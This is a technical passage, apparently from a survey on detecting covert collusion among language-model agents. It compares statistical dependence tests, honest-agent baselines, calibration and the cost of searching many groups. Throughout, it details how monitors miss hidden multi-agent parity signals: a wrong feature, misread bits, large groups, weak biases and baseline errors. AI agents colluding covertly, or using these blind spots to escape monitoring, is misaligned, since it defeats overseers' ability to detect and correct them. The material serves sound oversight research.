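In the last row, interaction information is +1 both for a parity that no triple reveals and for four copies that any pair reveals, so its sign no longer separates synergy from redundancy. Streitberg's measure is also far from zero for the four copies. A nonzero value means only that the group doesn't split into independent parts, so a monitor looking for hidden dependence must also check the smaller sets. Liu and colleagues suggest calling an interaction purely synergistic only if no smaller set within the group has an interaction.

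Testing the smaller sets can also save work. Liu and colleagues note that if these sets show no dependence, testing for the interaction reduces to testing for mutual independence, and dHSIC or the Lancaster score is enough. The monitor needs Streitberg's version when honest messages already depend on one another in smaller sets, which is likely when agents work on a shared task.

The full test takes a lot of computation. It has to reject every way of dividing the group in two. A group of k agents has 2^(k−1) − 1 such divisions, which is three for a triple, seven for four agents and 15 for five. For groups of four or five, the time to compute one score grows with the cube of the number of rounds, compared with the square for the other two tests. Liu and colleagues timed the test on brain scans of 50 people, using a 2015 iMac. For 500 randomly drawn sets of brain regions, it took 13 seconds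 for triples, 2 minutes 41 seconds for sets of four and 29 minutes for sets of five.

### How the tests compare in simulations

Sejdinovic and colleagues simulated three variables, X, Y and Z, each with several coordinates, and made only the first coordinates dependent. In one dataset, the sign of the product of X's and Y's first coordinates determined the sign of Z's. This is the XOR rule applied to signs, so every pair of variables was independent. In the other, Z's first coordinate was the square of X's, the square of Y's or the product of the two, chosen with equal probability, plus a little noise, so Z also depended on X and Y individually. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the Lancaster score had more power than the score for mutual independence that dHSIC generalizes, except in the second dataset when the variables had five or fewer coordinates. Its advantage in the XOR-like data was largest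 with many coordinates.

Rubenstein and colleagues compared the Lancaster test with one that treats two variables as a single variable and checks it against the third. They used time series in which each value carried over half of the previous one, and generated 300 datasets of 1,200 observations for each strength of dependence. When the sign of X times Y pushed Z up or down, the pairs were independent, and the Lancaster test reached high power at strengths where the other test had little. When Z followed the sum of X and Y, so that each pair was dependent too, the other test had more power.

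Rubenstein and colleagues also tried the Lancaster test on real data, using exchange rates between the pound, the dollar and the euro at five-minute intervals. Any two of the rates should determine the third, because traders would exploit a mismatch. With 800 observations, the test rejected all three ways of splitting the rates. When they replaced one series with its values from a later period, it rejected none. Pairwise tests also detected dependence in the original data, so this example confirms that the Lancaster test behaves sensibly but doesn't show an advantage over them.

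Liu and colleagues tested groups of up to five variables, mostly with only 80 observations. In one simulation, the first two variables depended on each other, as did the other three, but the two sets were independent. Only the Streitberg test detected this split. In another, the fifth variable was the sum of the other four, wrapped around at 4 as the hours on a clock wrap around at 12, so any four of the variables were independent. They applied this rule to a growing share of the observations and filled the rest with noise. As the share approached 100%, the Lancaster and Streitberg tests detected the dependence almost every time. dHSIC had low power with 80 observations and needed about 1,000 to do comparably well.

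A calculation with fair bits suggests why the gap is so wide. With the equality kernel, the dHSIC score is proportional to the sum of the squared parity averages of every subset with two or more members. A triple has 4 such subsets, and a group of five has 26. If only the full group of five carries a signal, one of the 26 terms contains it and the other 25 contain only sampling noise. The Lancaster score keeps only the term for the full group. The same calculation also explains the opposite result when pairs are strongly dependent, because the discarded terms then contain most of the evidence. Rubenstein and colleagues consider it an open problem to explain in general which test is more sensitive.

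None of these simulations uses text. The proofs apply to agents' messages if their assumptions hold, but the sample sizes may not, because they vary with the strength of the dependence and how accurately the monitor can measure it.

### Choosing what to read in a message

Someone must choose which features to extract before any of these scores can be computed. Suppose a group's dependence lies in whether each message has an even or an odd number of words, but the monitor records the first letter of each message. If first letters are unrelated to word counts, the recorded bits are independent, and the test raises alarms only at its false-alarm rate, however many rounds it uses. Choosing the wrong feature for one agent is enough to cause this. A monitor that reads the right feature for four agents and the wrong one for the fifth has only four bits of a five-way parity, and those four look like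 independent coin flips.

A monitor may also have the right feature and read it imperfectly. If the feature is whether a message expresses doubt, for example, a classifier will get some messages wrong. Suppose the monitor misreads each bit with probability p, independently of the other bits and of the bit's true value. With bits written as +1 and −1, a misreading multiplies the bit by −1. On average, each bit therefore gets multiplied by (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p. The group's parity picks up one such factor for each of its k members, and the averages of independent factors multiply, so

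measured parity bias = ε · (1 − 2p)^k.

The number of rounds a test needs is inversely proportional to the square of the bias, so misreading multiplies the number of rounds by 1 / (1 − 2p)^(2k).

| Share of bits misread | Rounds needed, k = 3 | Rounds needed, k = 6 | Rounds needed, k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | × 1.3 | × 1.6 | × 2.3 |
| 10% | × 3.8 | × 14.6 | × 87 |
| 20% | × 21 | × 459 | × 27,000 |

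Only a monitor that reads every bit correctly can detect a parity spread over ten messages as easily as one spread over three. A classifier that is 80% accurate, which would be respectable for many judgments about text, cannot in practice detect a ten-way parity if its errors are independent. But if the classifier misreads four agents in exactly the same rounds, the four sign changes cancel and the parity is unchanged.

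Recording many features of each message reduces the risk of missing the one that carries the signal. But each member of a group could carry the signal in a different feature, so the analysis has to test every combination of features, and each test adds another chance of a false alarm. With 20 features per message, a group of three has 8,000 combinations and a group of six has 64 million.

### Long feature lists and short records

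A kernel test on whole embeddings does not require choosing a feature, since the embedding may reflect whatever feature the agents are using. However, the test loses power because a Gaussian kernel depends on the distance between two messages, which combines the differences in all their coordinates. A common rule sets the kernel's bandwidth from the typical distance between messages. Under that rule, if the coordinates are independent normal variables with variance 1, a difference of two units in the one coordinate that carries the signal lowers the similarity by about a fifth when there are 10 coordinates and by about 2% when there are 100.

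In a three-way test on messages with m coordinates each, there are m³ ways to take one coordinate from each of three agents, and only one of them carries the signal. With a simple kernel that multiplies matching coordinates and adds up the products, the noise from all the combinations grows as the square root of their number. By a rough calculation, going from 1 coordinate to 10 therefore multiplies the number of rounds needed by √1000, or about 32. Sejdinovic and colleagues also found in simulations that the three-way dependence became harder to detect as they added irrelevant coordinates.

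A less obvious failure is that too large a bandwidth can leave a monitor effectively running a pairwise test. Pfister and colleagues show that as the bandwidth σ grows, dHSIC with a Gaussian kernel approaches a test that can detect only pairwise dependence. For bits written as +1 and −1, a bandwidth of 3 gives the triple's parity only about 0.11 times the weight of each pair's. The Lancaster score on bits doesn't have this problem, because centring leaves only the three-way term and the bandwidth just rescales it.

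Short records distort the entropy-based scores in a different way. The usual method estimates each pattern's probability as the share of rounds in which it occurred and puts these shares into the entropy formula. Patterns that happen not to occur count as impossible, so the group looks more predictable than it is. The entropy estimate is too low by approximately (M − 1) / (2T · ln 2) bits, where M is the number of possible patterns and T the number of rounds. A single bit has 2 patterns and a group of k bits has 2^k, so the group's entropy comes out much too low while the separate entropies are nearly right. Total correlation is the sum of the separate entropies minus the group's entropy, so it comes out too high.

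For three unrelated coins and 20 rounds, the estimated total correlation averages about 0.14 bits, although the true value is zero. A real parity bias of 0.5 produces a true total correlation of only 0.19 bits. The error is much larger in larger groups. Ten agents have 1,024 possible patterns, but 20 rounds can contain at most 20 of them, so the estimated group entropy can't exceed log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits. The ten agents' separate estimated entropies typically add up to about 9.6 bits. Ten agents flipping unrelated coins will therefore seem to have a total correlation of more than 5 bits. A monitor that ranked candidate groups by this estimate would put the largest groups first.

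The parity average has no such bias, since for fair coins it averages zero however few rounds there are. The kernel scores have a bias that shrinks in proportion to 1/T. Shuffling corrects for this, because the shuffled data have the same number of rounds and the same bias. Pfister and colleagues prove that their shuffling test keeps to its target false-alarm rate at any sample size. A faster method, which approximates the distribution of the score by a formula, has no such guarantee. With ten independent variables and a target of 5%, its false-alarm rate was 40% at 100 observations and 21% at 200.

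The guarantee for shuffling holds only if rounds are independent of one another, which they rarely are in conversations. If two agents' messages both gradually get longer over a discussion, they will look related even if neither agent reads the other's messages. Shuffling removes the gradual change and so makes such coincidences look rarer than they are. Rubenstein and colleagues showed this with three unconnected time series of 1,000 observations each, in 200 runs per setting. As each series depended more on its own past, the shuffling test's false-alarm rate rose far above the intended 5%.

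Their alternative, the wild bootstrap, leaves the rounds in order and multiplies each round's contribution to the score by a random weight that changes slowly from one round to the next. This kept the false alarm rate at or below 5% in the same experiment. The method relies on the assumption that dependence between rounds weakens as they get further apart, which may not hold for agents that can see the whole conversation.

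## Dependence among honest agents and the baseline for a test

Most of the examples so far used independent coin flips as the honest baseline. Real agents often run on the same base model, follow similar prompts, work on the same task and read one another's earlier messages. Each of these makes their messages dependent, even without a covert signal. A test of independence will therefore flag almost any group of honest agents, given enough rounds.

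Honest work can also produce dependence that no pair of reports shows, so testing only for that kind of dependence doesn't solve the problem. Suppose one agent reports whether a server was up on Monday night, a second reports whether it was up on Tuesday night, and a third reports whether its status differed between the two nights. The third report is the XOR of the other two. If the server has a 50% chance of being up each night, independently of other nights, every pair of reports is independent, but the three together have a parity bias of 1. A joint test would therefore flag these agents even though their reports are honest.

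### How alike language models are

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. They looked at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, since two accurate models will agree on many right answers. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and three wrong options per question, the average pair chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random. On the other, with 349 models, the average pair did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same developer agreed more often, as did more accurate models.

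A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated relationship between them. A monitor designed on the assumption that honest agents' errors are independent would have flagged the two models as colluding.

More recent studies find the same thing in panels of models that judge other models' work. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families classify how pairs of sentences relate, and recorded where each model disagreed with the majority of 100 human annotators. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts k votes with average correlation r into an equivalent number of independent ones:

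effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) · r).

This gives about 2.2 for the nine judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors at the same rates would produce fewer than one such item.

Using different models reduces the dependence but doesn't remove it. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports error correlations of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different ones, so its 21 judges amount to about 2.6 independent votes. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026), 16 votes from a single model amount to between 1.9 and 2.6 independent votes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

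Ignoring this dependence can make an inconclusive result look significant. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) analyses 1,000 votes that ten judges cast on 100 items. Treating every vote as independent gives a z-score of 2.03, just above the usual 5% threshold of 1.96, but grouping the votes by item gives 1.52.

These studies concern answers to fixed questions, and most of their figures come from comparing models two at a time. It is still unknown how often honest agents in conversation show a dependence that does not appear in any pair of them.

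### Shuffling when the task changes

Shuffling each agent's rounds separately, as in the kernel tests, makes a baseline from the monitored messages, so it needs no other data. But this baseline is right only if honest agents' messages are independent of each other, and they aren't when the agents share a task that varies from round to round.

Suppose four honest agents look after a computer system. Half of the rounds are routine and half involve an incident. The monitor records +1 if a message contains a warning and −1 if it doesn't. Each agent includes a warning with probability 0.9 during an incident and 0.1 in a routine round. The agents decide separately and never read one another's messages.

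| Rounds | Average of each bit | Four-way parity average |
|---|---|---|
| Incident | +0.8 | 0.8⁴ = 0.41 |
| Routine | −0.8 | (−0.8)⁴ = 0.41 |
| All rounds | 0 | 0.41 |
| All rounds, after shuffling each agent's messages | 0 | 0 |

Shuffling puts one agent's incident message next to another's routine message, so the shuffled bits look like unrelated fair coins. Over 20 rounds, unrelated coins produce 15 or more rounds with an even number of warnings about 2.1% of the time, while these honest agents do so about 43% of the time. The error gets worse with more data, and over 100 rounds a test with an intended false-alarm rate of 4.4% raises an alarm on these agents more than 99% of the time.

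The correlation between any two agents in the example is 0.64, which is higher than most of the measurements above. With Kohli's correlation of 0.39, the same model gives a parity average of 0.15 and a false-alarm rate of about 9% over 20 rounds, which is still four times the intended rate.

Streitberg's correction removed the effect of two separate conversations, but it doesn't help here. One cause lies behind all four bits, so they don't split into independent blocks, and the correction gives 0.41 − 3 × 0.41 = −0.82. Testing groups of three doesn't reliably avoid the problem either. Their parities of +0.51 and −0.51 cancel only because the two kinds of round are equally common. If incidents make up a fifth of the rounds, the three-way parity average is 0.39 even after centring.

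If each round is labelled as an incident or as routine, the monitor can shuffle rounds only among those with the same label. The shuffled parity average is then also 0.41, and the excess false alarms disappear. This works only if the label captures everything the agents have in common.

Kohli's data show that a reasonable label can fail to explain most of the correlation among honest judges. Kohli grouped the items by difficulty, measured by how much the human annotators disagreed, and shuffled each judge's errors only among items of similar difficulty. The shuffled errors had an average correlation of 0.06, and none of the 10,000 shuffles came near the real 0.39. A monitor using this baseline would have raised an alarm on nine judges that never exchanged a message. The judges ran at temperature 0, which makes a model's answer to a given item nearly deterministic, so the remaining correlation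 must come from details of the items that the difficulty label doesn't capture.

Shifting one agent's record by several rounds, instead of shuffling it, preserves the order of that agent's messages, which helps when each message depends on the agent's previous ones. The method assumes that the agent behaves similarly throughout the record and that any honest link between agents fades over the length of the shift. Like shuffling, it is weak when tasks vary, because the shifted messages no longer match the tasks that prompted them. A short shift also weakens a slow trend over the whole conversation but doesn't remove it.

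### Conditioning on what the agents share

Shuffling within task types is a simple way to test for conditional independence. Two variables X and Y are conditionally independent given Z if, once Z is known, learning X doesn't change the odds of Y. Here X and Y would be message features and Z the context the agents share.

Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, proved that no test of conditional independence works in general when Z is continuous. If a test keeps its false-alarm rate at or below α for every distribution under which X and Y are independent given Z, then its power is at most α against every distribution under which they are dependent given Z, however large the sample. This is no better than raising alarms at random with probability α.

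The difficulty is roughly that a continuous Z never takes the same value twice, so some very intricate dependence of X and Y on Z could have produced any link between them in the data. A test that allows for every such dependence can never raise an alarm with confidence. When rounds are independent, ordinary independence tests avoid this problem by shuffling.

Text isn't continuous, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to a conversation, but the monitor faces a similar problem because a long context almost never repeats. If every context occurs once, each group of matching rounds contains only one round, and the monitor has nothing to shuffle. The monitor therefore has to assume something about how context affects honest messages, and Shah and Peters identify several assumptions that make testing possible.

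If Z takes only a few values, the monitor can run a separate test for each value and combine the results. This is the within-task shuffle again, and it requires the monitor to assume that its few categories are enough.

A monitor can also assume that regression can learn how context affects messages. Shah and Peters's test predicts X from Z and Y from Z, multiplies the two prediction errors in each round, and checks whether the products average zero. The product of the two mean squared prediction errors must shrink faster than 1/T, where T is the number of rounds. The test as proposed measures dependence between two variables, so it would need to be extended to detect parity among three agents.

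Running a general independence test such as dHSIC on the prediction errors can give a false positive even when the predictions are as accurate as possible. If difficult tasks make every agent's message length more variable, all agents will have large errors in the same rounds. The errors are then dependent, although the agents' messages are conditionally independent.

The last exception is when the distribution of X given Z is known. An operator that runs its own agents comes close to knowing it, because it can rerun the same model on the same context and draw as many alternative messages as it likes. However, if the context contains a secret instruction to collude, the new messages will reflect it too.

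A test that conditions on too much can miss a covert signal. In the XOR example, if the third agent reads a and b before writing c, then a and b fully determine c, and a test that conditions on them finds nothing. But honest agents also react to earlier messages, because a language model draws each message at random from a distribution that its context determines. A test that leaves those messages out therefore raises false alarms. The monitor needs to know how an honest agent would respond to the same messages, so it must observe or simulate honest agents.

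Other agents can sometimes provide that comparison. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compares how often two models give the same wrong answer with an expected rate, derived partly from how often the remaining models' wrong answers to each question coincide. A monitor could do the same with agents outside a candidate group, but it would have to assume that the outsiders are honest and resemble one another as closely as the group's members do. If the group's members share a base model and the outsiders don't, the group's members will look suspicious even if they are honest.

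### Ten agents in a guessing game

In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Christoph Riedl measured dependence among agents that couldn't communicate. Ten instances of GPT-4.1 each guessed a whole number from 0 to 50, and the guesses had to add up to a hidden target. After each round, the agents learned only whether the total was too high or too low. They didn't know one another's guesses or how many agents were playing. Riedl ran 200 groups in each of three conditions: plain instructions, a different persona for each agent, and personas plus an instruction to think about what the other agents might do.

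The agents were openly pursuing an assigned goal and had no payload to hide, so the study measures coordination rather than covert signalling. But a monitor has to allow for honest causes of dependence, such as these agents' shared feedback and nearly identical instructions.

Riedl recorded whether each guess was relatively high or low compared with an equal share of the target. For every triplet of agents, he calculated how much their current guesses revealed about the group's error in the next round, then subtracted what the most informative pair in the triplet revealed. A positive result means the triplet carries information that no pair in it does. The group's score was the median across all 120 triplets of its ten agents.

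This triplet gain was close to zero in both persona conditions. With plain instructions it was slightly positive (p = 0.026), which Riedl attributes to temporary correlations and oscillation. In the condition with the extra instruction, triplets predicted the group's next error, but the best pair within each triplet predicted it about as well. So even agents that coordinated successfully showed little sign of typical three-way dependence.

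This result is much less informative about covert signals because it uses the median. If exactly three of the ten agents shared a parity, only one of the 120 triplets would contain all three, and even the highest possible score for that triplet would barely change the median. A monitor would have to look at the largest score instead, and require stronger evidence to account for having searched all 120 triplets.

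Riedl compared the scores with two kinds of shuffled data. The first shuffle exchanges the agents' guesses within each round, which breaks any link between an agent's identity and its behaviour but keeps the group's total. The second rearranges short blocks of rounds, moving all ten agents together. Both suit his questions about roles and about prediction from one round to the next, but neither would work as a general baseline for covert signals. Exchanging bits among a group's members leaves their product unchanged, so comparing with the first shuffle can't reveal a parity of the whole group. The second shuffle keeps each round's messages together, so any dependence within a round also appears in the shuffled data.

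A separate test checked whether a group's error predicts its own next value better than the individual agents' guesses do, summing what each guess predicts alone. About 3.5% of the 600 groups, or about 21, had a p-value below 0.05. If there were no effect, a calibrated test would be expected to produce such p-values in 5% of the groups, or 30. This count is therefore no evidence of synergy.

Riedl nevertheless reports a combined p-value below 10⁻¹⁶ using Fisher's method, which sums −2 ln p over all groups. Both results can be correct, since many groups might have p-values that are low but above 0.05, or a few might have extremely small ones. A single p-value recorded as exactly zero, which is possible with 200 shuffles, would make the sum infinite.

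In a repeat of the experiment with a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, almost the same share of groups (3.3%) had p-values below 0.05, but the combined p-value was 1.000. If the individual p-values had been calibrated, a combined value that close to 1 would be as rare as one equally close to 0. Either ties between real and shuffled scores or a poorly matched baseline could produce it. Fisher's method can't separate synergy from a small baseline error that recurs in every group.

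The choice of baseline reversed the results of another of Riedl's tests, which measures synergy between pairs of agents. The table gives its p-values when he divided the guesses into three levels instead of two. One version of the test removes a linear trend from each agent's guesses. The other compares the guesses with those of simulated agents that follow the feedback mechanically and don't coordinate.

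| Condition | Straight-line trend removed | Compared with simulated agents |
|---|---|---|
| Plain instructions | 0.0004 | 0.999 |
| Personas | 0.000003 | 0.896 |
| Personas and thinking about others | 0.991 | 0.025 |

Only the first two conditions show synergy with the first baseline, and only the third does with the second. Riedl regards the second as the stricter test and attributes the 0.991 to sparse data. Riedl and Rosas later described the main tests, which used two levels, as confirming synergy. Those tests do point that way on average, but a monitor that has to accuse a particular group of agents needs a result that doesn't depend on the choice of baseline.

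### Control runs and conformal calibration

A monitor can avoid modelling honest behaviour by collecting runs in which it knows that the agents are honest. It then needs a threshold, and conformal calibration provides one without assuming any particular distribution of scores. The monitor scores m honest runs, sorts the scores from lowest to highest, and uses the one in position

(1 − α)(m + 1), rounded up,

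as its threshold, where α is the intended false-alarm rate. With 99 runs and α = 1%, the position is 99, so the monitor raises an alarm only if a new run scores higher than all 99. If the new run is also honest and comes from the same conditions, each of the 100 runs is equally likely to have the highest score, so the chance of a false alarm is 1 in 100.

The 1% is an average over the sets of control runs that the monitor might have collected. With 99 runs, the threshold's true false-alarm rate has about a 5% chance of exceeding 3%. A target of 0.1% requires at least 999 runs. These must be complete runs, not individual rounds, because the rounds within a conversation depend on one another.

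The more serious assumption is that new runs resemble the control runs. Mohsin and Rahman tested this with their activation probes. They wrote each private instruction in five different wordings and always tested the monitor on a wording that the probe hadn't seen in training. When they set the threshold in the usual way, the guaranteed false-alarm rate did not hold, because honest agents with private instructions scored higher than expected on the unfamiliar wordings.

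Setting the threshold on runs with a wording also kept out of the probe's training restored the guarantee. These calibration runs, like the test runs, then used wording that was absent from the training data. The measured false-alarm rate was 1.0% for a target of 1%, and 5.6% for a target of 5%. The repair assumes that later changes in wording will affect the scores about as much as the held-out one did.

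A similar problem arose when Mohsin and Rahman moved a monitor between committee decisions and code reviews without adjusting it. The probe still ranked colluding runs above honest ones almost perfectly, but a threshold set for 1% false alarms produced 2.5% in one direction and 4.0% in the other. Telling the agents that a monitor was reading their messages and internal states lowered the scores, so false alarms fell almost to zero but the monitor also caught fewer colluders. In each case the monitor needs a new threshold based on honest runs under the new conditions, but no new examples of collusion.

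Control runs must also include the honest behaviour that most resembles collusion. Mohsin and Rahman re-implemented a published detector that compares each agent's internal state with that of normal agents. The detector flagged 19% of agents that had no special instructions, but 76% of agents that coordinated privately for an honest purpose. If an operator's agents legitimately work in teams, control runs in which the agents work alone would set the threshold too low.

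In *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations*, Mohamed Chahine Ghanem proposes a detector that combines several of these methods. It compares behaviour with a baseline made by shuffling the agents' identities, and sets its threshold by conformal calibration on control runs. Shuffling assumes that honest agents are interchangeable, which is false if one is a buyer and another an auditor. Ghanem states that all the numerical results in the paper are placeholders, so there is no evidence yet of how well the detector works.

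The agents in the control runs also have to be honest. With 99 runs and a 1% target, the threshold is the highest control score, so a single run with colluding agents could raise it to the level of the signal the monitor is meant to catch. The safest controls are runs that the operator sets up itself, with instructions it has checked and no private channels, but these are the runs most likely to differ from the agents' ordinary work.

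## The number of groups and the cost of testing them all

Every test so far examined a group that the monitor had already picked. An overseer who suspects a covert signal usually doesn't know which agents carry it, so the monitor has to consider every group that might. Among n agents there are

C(n, k) = n! / (k! · (n − k)!)

groups of size k. Counting all sizes from two upward gives 2^n − n − 1 groups, because n agents form 2^n sets, of which one is empty and n contain a single agent.

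| Agents | Pairs | Triples | Groups of five | All groups of two or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 120 | 252 | 1,013 |
| 50 | 1,225 | 19,600 | 2,118,760 | about 1.1 × 10^15 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | about 166 million | about 8.25 trillion | about 10^301 |

The roughly 1,200 agents in the July 2026 incident at OpenAI form about 287 million triples. Testing that many groups takes computing time and more rounds of messages. The extra rounds are necessary because some innocent groups will look suspicious by chance, and a real signal has to stand out from the most suspicious of them. For large groups, computing time becomes the tighter limit.

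### False alarms when there are many tests

If a monitor tests all 19,600 triples among 50 honest agents, each at a false-alarm rate of 5%, it raises 980 false alarms on average. A monitor that has to accuse particular agents needs to control the family-wise error rate, which is the probability of at least one false alarm across all the tests.

Bonferroni's correction keeps this rate at or below α by running each of M tests at a false-alarm rate of α/M. Lin (2025) gives a short proof in *STATS 300C*, notes on a Stanford course taught by Emmanuel Candès. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, so the probability of any false alarm is at most M times α/M, which is α. The proof doesn't require the tests to be independent. This matters because each of the 50 agents belongs to 1,176 triples, so tests of different triples can be dependent.

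Holm's method improves slightly on Bonferroni's. It uses each test's p-value, which is the probability, under the honest baseline, of a score at least as extreme as the observed one. The monitor compares the smallest p-value with α/M, the next with α/(M − 1), and so on, flagging groups until a p-value exceeds its threshold. For three tests at α = 5%, the thresholds are 1.67%, 2.5% and 5%. Holm's method has the same guarantee as Bonferroni's and never flags fewer groups. But its first step is the same, so it doesn't help a monitor that only needs to detect whether any group is signalling. The lecture notes *High-dimensional inference* point out that this first threshold is still very strict when M is large.

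Rubenstein and colleagues showed that the Lancaster test needs neither correction, because it rejects only if all three of its tests reject. A search over groups, by contrast, raises an alarm if any one test rejects.

A more lenient approach is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among all alarms. The usual procedure, by Benjamini and Hochberg, finds the largest j for which the j-th smallest p-value is at most jα/M, and flags the j groups with the smallest p-values. This helps when many groups are signalling, because each one found loosens the threshold for the rest. If no group is signalling, every alarm is false, so the false discovery rate equals the family-wise error rate. The guarantee that the false discovery rate stays at or below α assumes that the tests are independent or positively dependent in a particular sense. Without that assumption, a monitor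 with 19,600 tests has to divide the thresholds by about 10.5.

### One hidden triple among 50 agents

Suppose that 50 agents each send one message per round and the monitor extracts one bit from each message. The parity of three agents' bits has a bias of 0.2, so it takes its favoured value in 60% of rounds. There is no other dependence, the rounds are independent, and the honest baseline is 50 fair coins. These assumptions make detection easier. The monitor tests for a deviation in either direction because it is unknown whether the parity favours +1 or −1.

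Under the honest baseline, a triple's average parity over T rounds, multiplied by √T, is approximately a standard normal variable. For the signalling triple, it centres on ε√T instead. To have 80% power, ε√T must exceed the alarm threshold z by 0.84, so the monitor needs

T = ((z + 0.84) / ε)²

rounds. If it already knows which triple to test, the 5% threshold is 1.96, and the formula gives about 196 rounds.

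Testing all 19,600 triples with Bonferroni's correction raises the threshold to 4.70. After 196 rounds the hidden triple's score still averages 0.2 × √196 = 2.8, so its chance of passing the threshold falls from 80% to about 3%. Returning it to 80% takes about 770 rounds.

| Groups tested, with the signalling group among them | Number of tests | Threshold z | Rounds for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
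| One known triple | 1 | 1.96 | 196 |
| All triples | 19,600 | 4.70 | 770 |
| All groups of five | 2,118,760 | 5.58 | 1,030 |
| All triples, 20 features per message | 156.8 million | 6.29 | 1,270 |
| All groups of two or more | about 1.1 × 10^15 | 8.40 | 2,140 |

The fourth row covers all 8,000 combinations of features for each triple. Multiplying the number of tests by 8,000 adds only about 65% to the number of rounds. The number of rounds grows with the square of the threshold, which is close to √(2 ln M) for large M, so the number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the number of tests. In this example, ten times as many tests require roughly 130 more rounds.

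The number of rounds needed depends much more on the strength of the signal than on the number of groups tested. If the bias were 0.1 instead of 0.2, testing all triples would take nearly 3,100 rounds, which is more than it takes to test every possible group at a bias of 0.2. A classifier that misreads 10% of the bits would have almost the same effect.

Controlling the false discovery rate takes somewhat fewer rounds than Bonferroni's correction if there are several signals. Suppose 48 of the 50 agents form 16 separate triples, each with a bias of 0.2. By a rough calculation, Benjamini and Hochberg's procedure then finds 80% of the triples after about 620 rounds, compared with 770 for Bonferroni's correction. With one hidden triple, the two procedures are practically the same.

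A large search also makes an error in the honest baseline more serious. Suppose shared tasks give every honest triple a parity average of 0.02, but the monitor assumes it is zero. Over 770 rounds, this raises the false-alarm rate of a single 5% test to about 9%. But the probability of passing a threshold of 4.70 in the direction of the error rises 13-fold. Across 19,600 tests, the family-wise error rate goes from 5% to about 28%, if the triples' scores are otherwise close to independent. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, explain the general problem in genetics, where researchers test tens of thousands of genes at once. The family-wise error rate depends on the relative error in the smallest p-values, which can be very large even when the absolute error is too small to notice in one test.

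### Whether a better correction would help

Bonferroni's correction wastes little when the tests are independent. It adds up the probabilities of false alarms as if no two could occur together, yet the true family-wise error rate for independent tests is 4.88%, close to the intended 5%. A threshold that uses the full 5% saves only about one round in 770. Lin's notes also conclude that there is little room for improvement unless the tests are correlated.

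The parities of different triples are nearly independent. Even two triples that share two agents have uncorrelated parities under the honest baseline, because the product of abc and abd is cd, which averages zero. So adjusting the threshold won't help much, but an entirely different test might.

Statisticians have a way to limit what any test can do. Addario-Berry, Broutin and colleagues (2010), in *On Combinatorial Testing Problems*, consider normal data in which one unknown set from a known list has a raised mean. The test with the smallest total error compares the data's probability, averaged over all the sets that might be affected, with its probability under the null hypothesis. For the M = 19,600 triples, this averaged likelihood ratio is

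L = (1/M) · Σ_G Π_t (1 + ε · χ_G(t)),

where χ_G(t) is the parity of triple G in round t. The sum is over triples and the product is over rounds. If L varies little from 1 under the honest baseline, the two hypotheses assign nearly the same probabilities to the data and no test can separate them. More exactly, if the hidden triple is equally likely to be any of the M, a test's average power can exceed its false-alarm rate by at most

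½ · √(E[L²] − 1),

with E standing for the average under the honest baseline.

To calculate E[L²], which is called the second moment, square the sum. The result has one term for every ordered pair of triples, G and H. In a single round, the relevant average is

E[(1 + ε · χ_G)(1 + ε · χ_H)] = 1 + ε² if G and H are the same triple, and 1 if they differ,

because each parity averages zero and so does the product of two different ones. Brennan, Bresler and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical Query Algorithms and Low-Degree Tests Are Almost Equivalent*, use the same quantity, an inner product of two relative densities, to measure how much evidence two alternatives have in common. Independent rounds multiply, so after T rounds each pair contributes either (1 + ε²)^T or 1. Two triples drawn at random are the same with probability 1/M, and therefore

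E[L²] = 1 + ((1 + ε²)^T − 1) / C(n, k).

For a bias of 0.2, the term (1.04)^T reaches 19,600 after about 252 rounds. With far fewer rounds, the second moment is close to 1, so no test does much better than guessing. The table compares this limit with the Bonferroni search, counting an alarm on any triple as a detection.

| Rounds | Most power any test can have at a 5% false-alarm rate | Power of the Bonferroni search |
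|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.5% | 5% |
| 150 | 12% | 6% |
| 196 | 22% | 8% |
| 250 | 53% | 11% |
| 300 | no limit from this bound | 16% |

At 196 rounds, a monitor that knew the right triple would have 80% power, but the bound limits any search method to 22%. By the same bound, any search method needs at least about 273 rounds to reach 80% power. Bonferroni needs 770, but much of the difference comes from the bound being loose.

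Lin's notes contain a sharper result for a "needle in a haystack", where one of M independent normal scores has a raised mean. As M grows, even the best test becomes no better than guessing if that mean is a fixed fraction below √(2 ln M), while Bonferroni's power approaches 100% if it is a fixed fraction above. In the running example, ε√T reaches √(2 ln 19,600) after about 494 rounds, twice the number at which the second moment starts to grow rapidly. The two numbers differ because L is nearly always close to 1 under the null hypothesis but very occasionally enormous, and squaring gives those rare values too much weight. *On Statistical-Computational Gaps in Graph Combinatorial Testing Problems* (Choi, Patil and Rinaldo, 2026) describes the remedy, which is to exclude the rare configurations before calculating the second moment.

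The figure of 494 rounds is approximate, because parities averaged over hundreds of rounds are only roughly independent normal variables and 19,600 tests are too few for power to jump suddenly from none to full. At 494 rounds, the Bonferroni search flags the right triple about 40% of the time. Still, the result makes it unlikely that a better correction could reduce 770 rounds to anything near 196.

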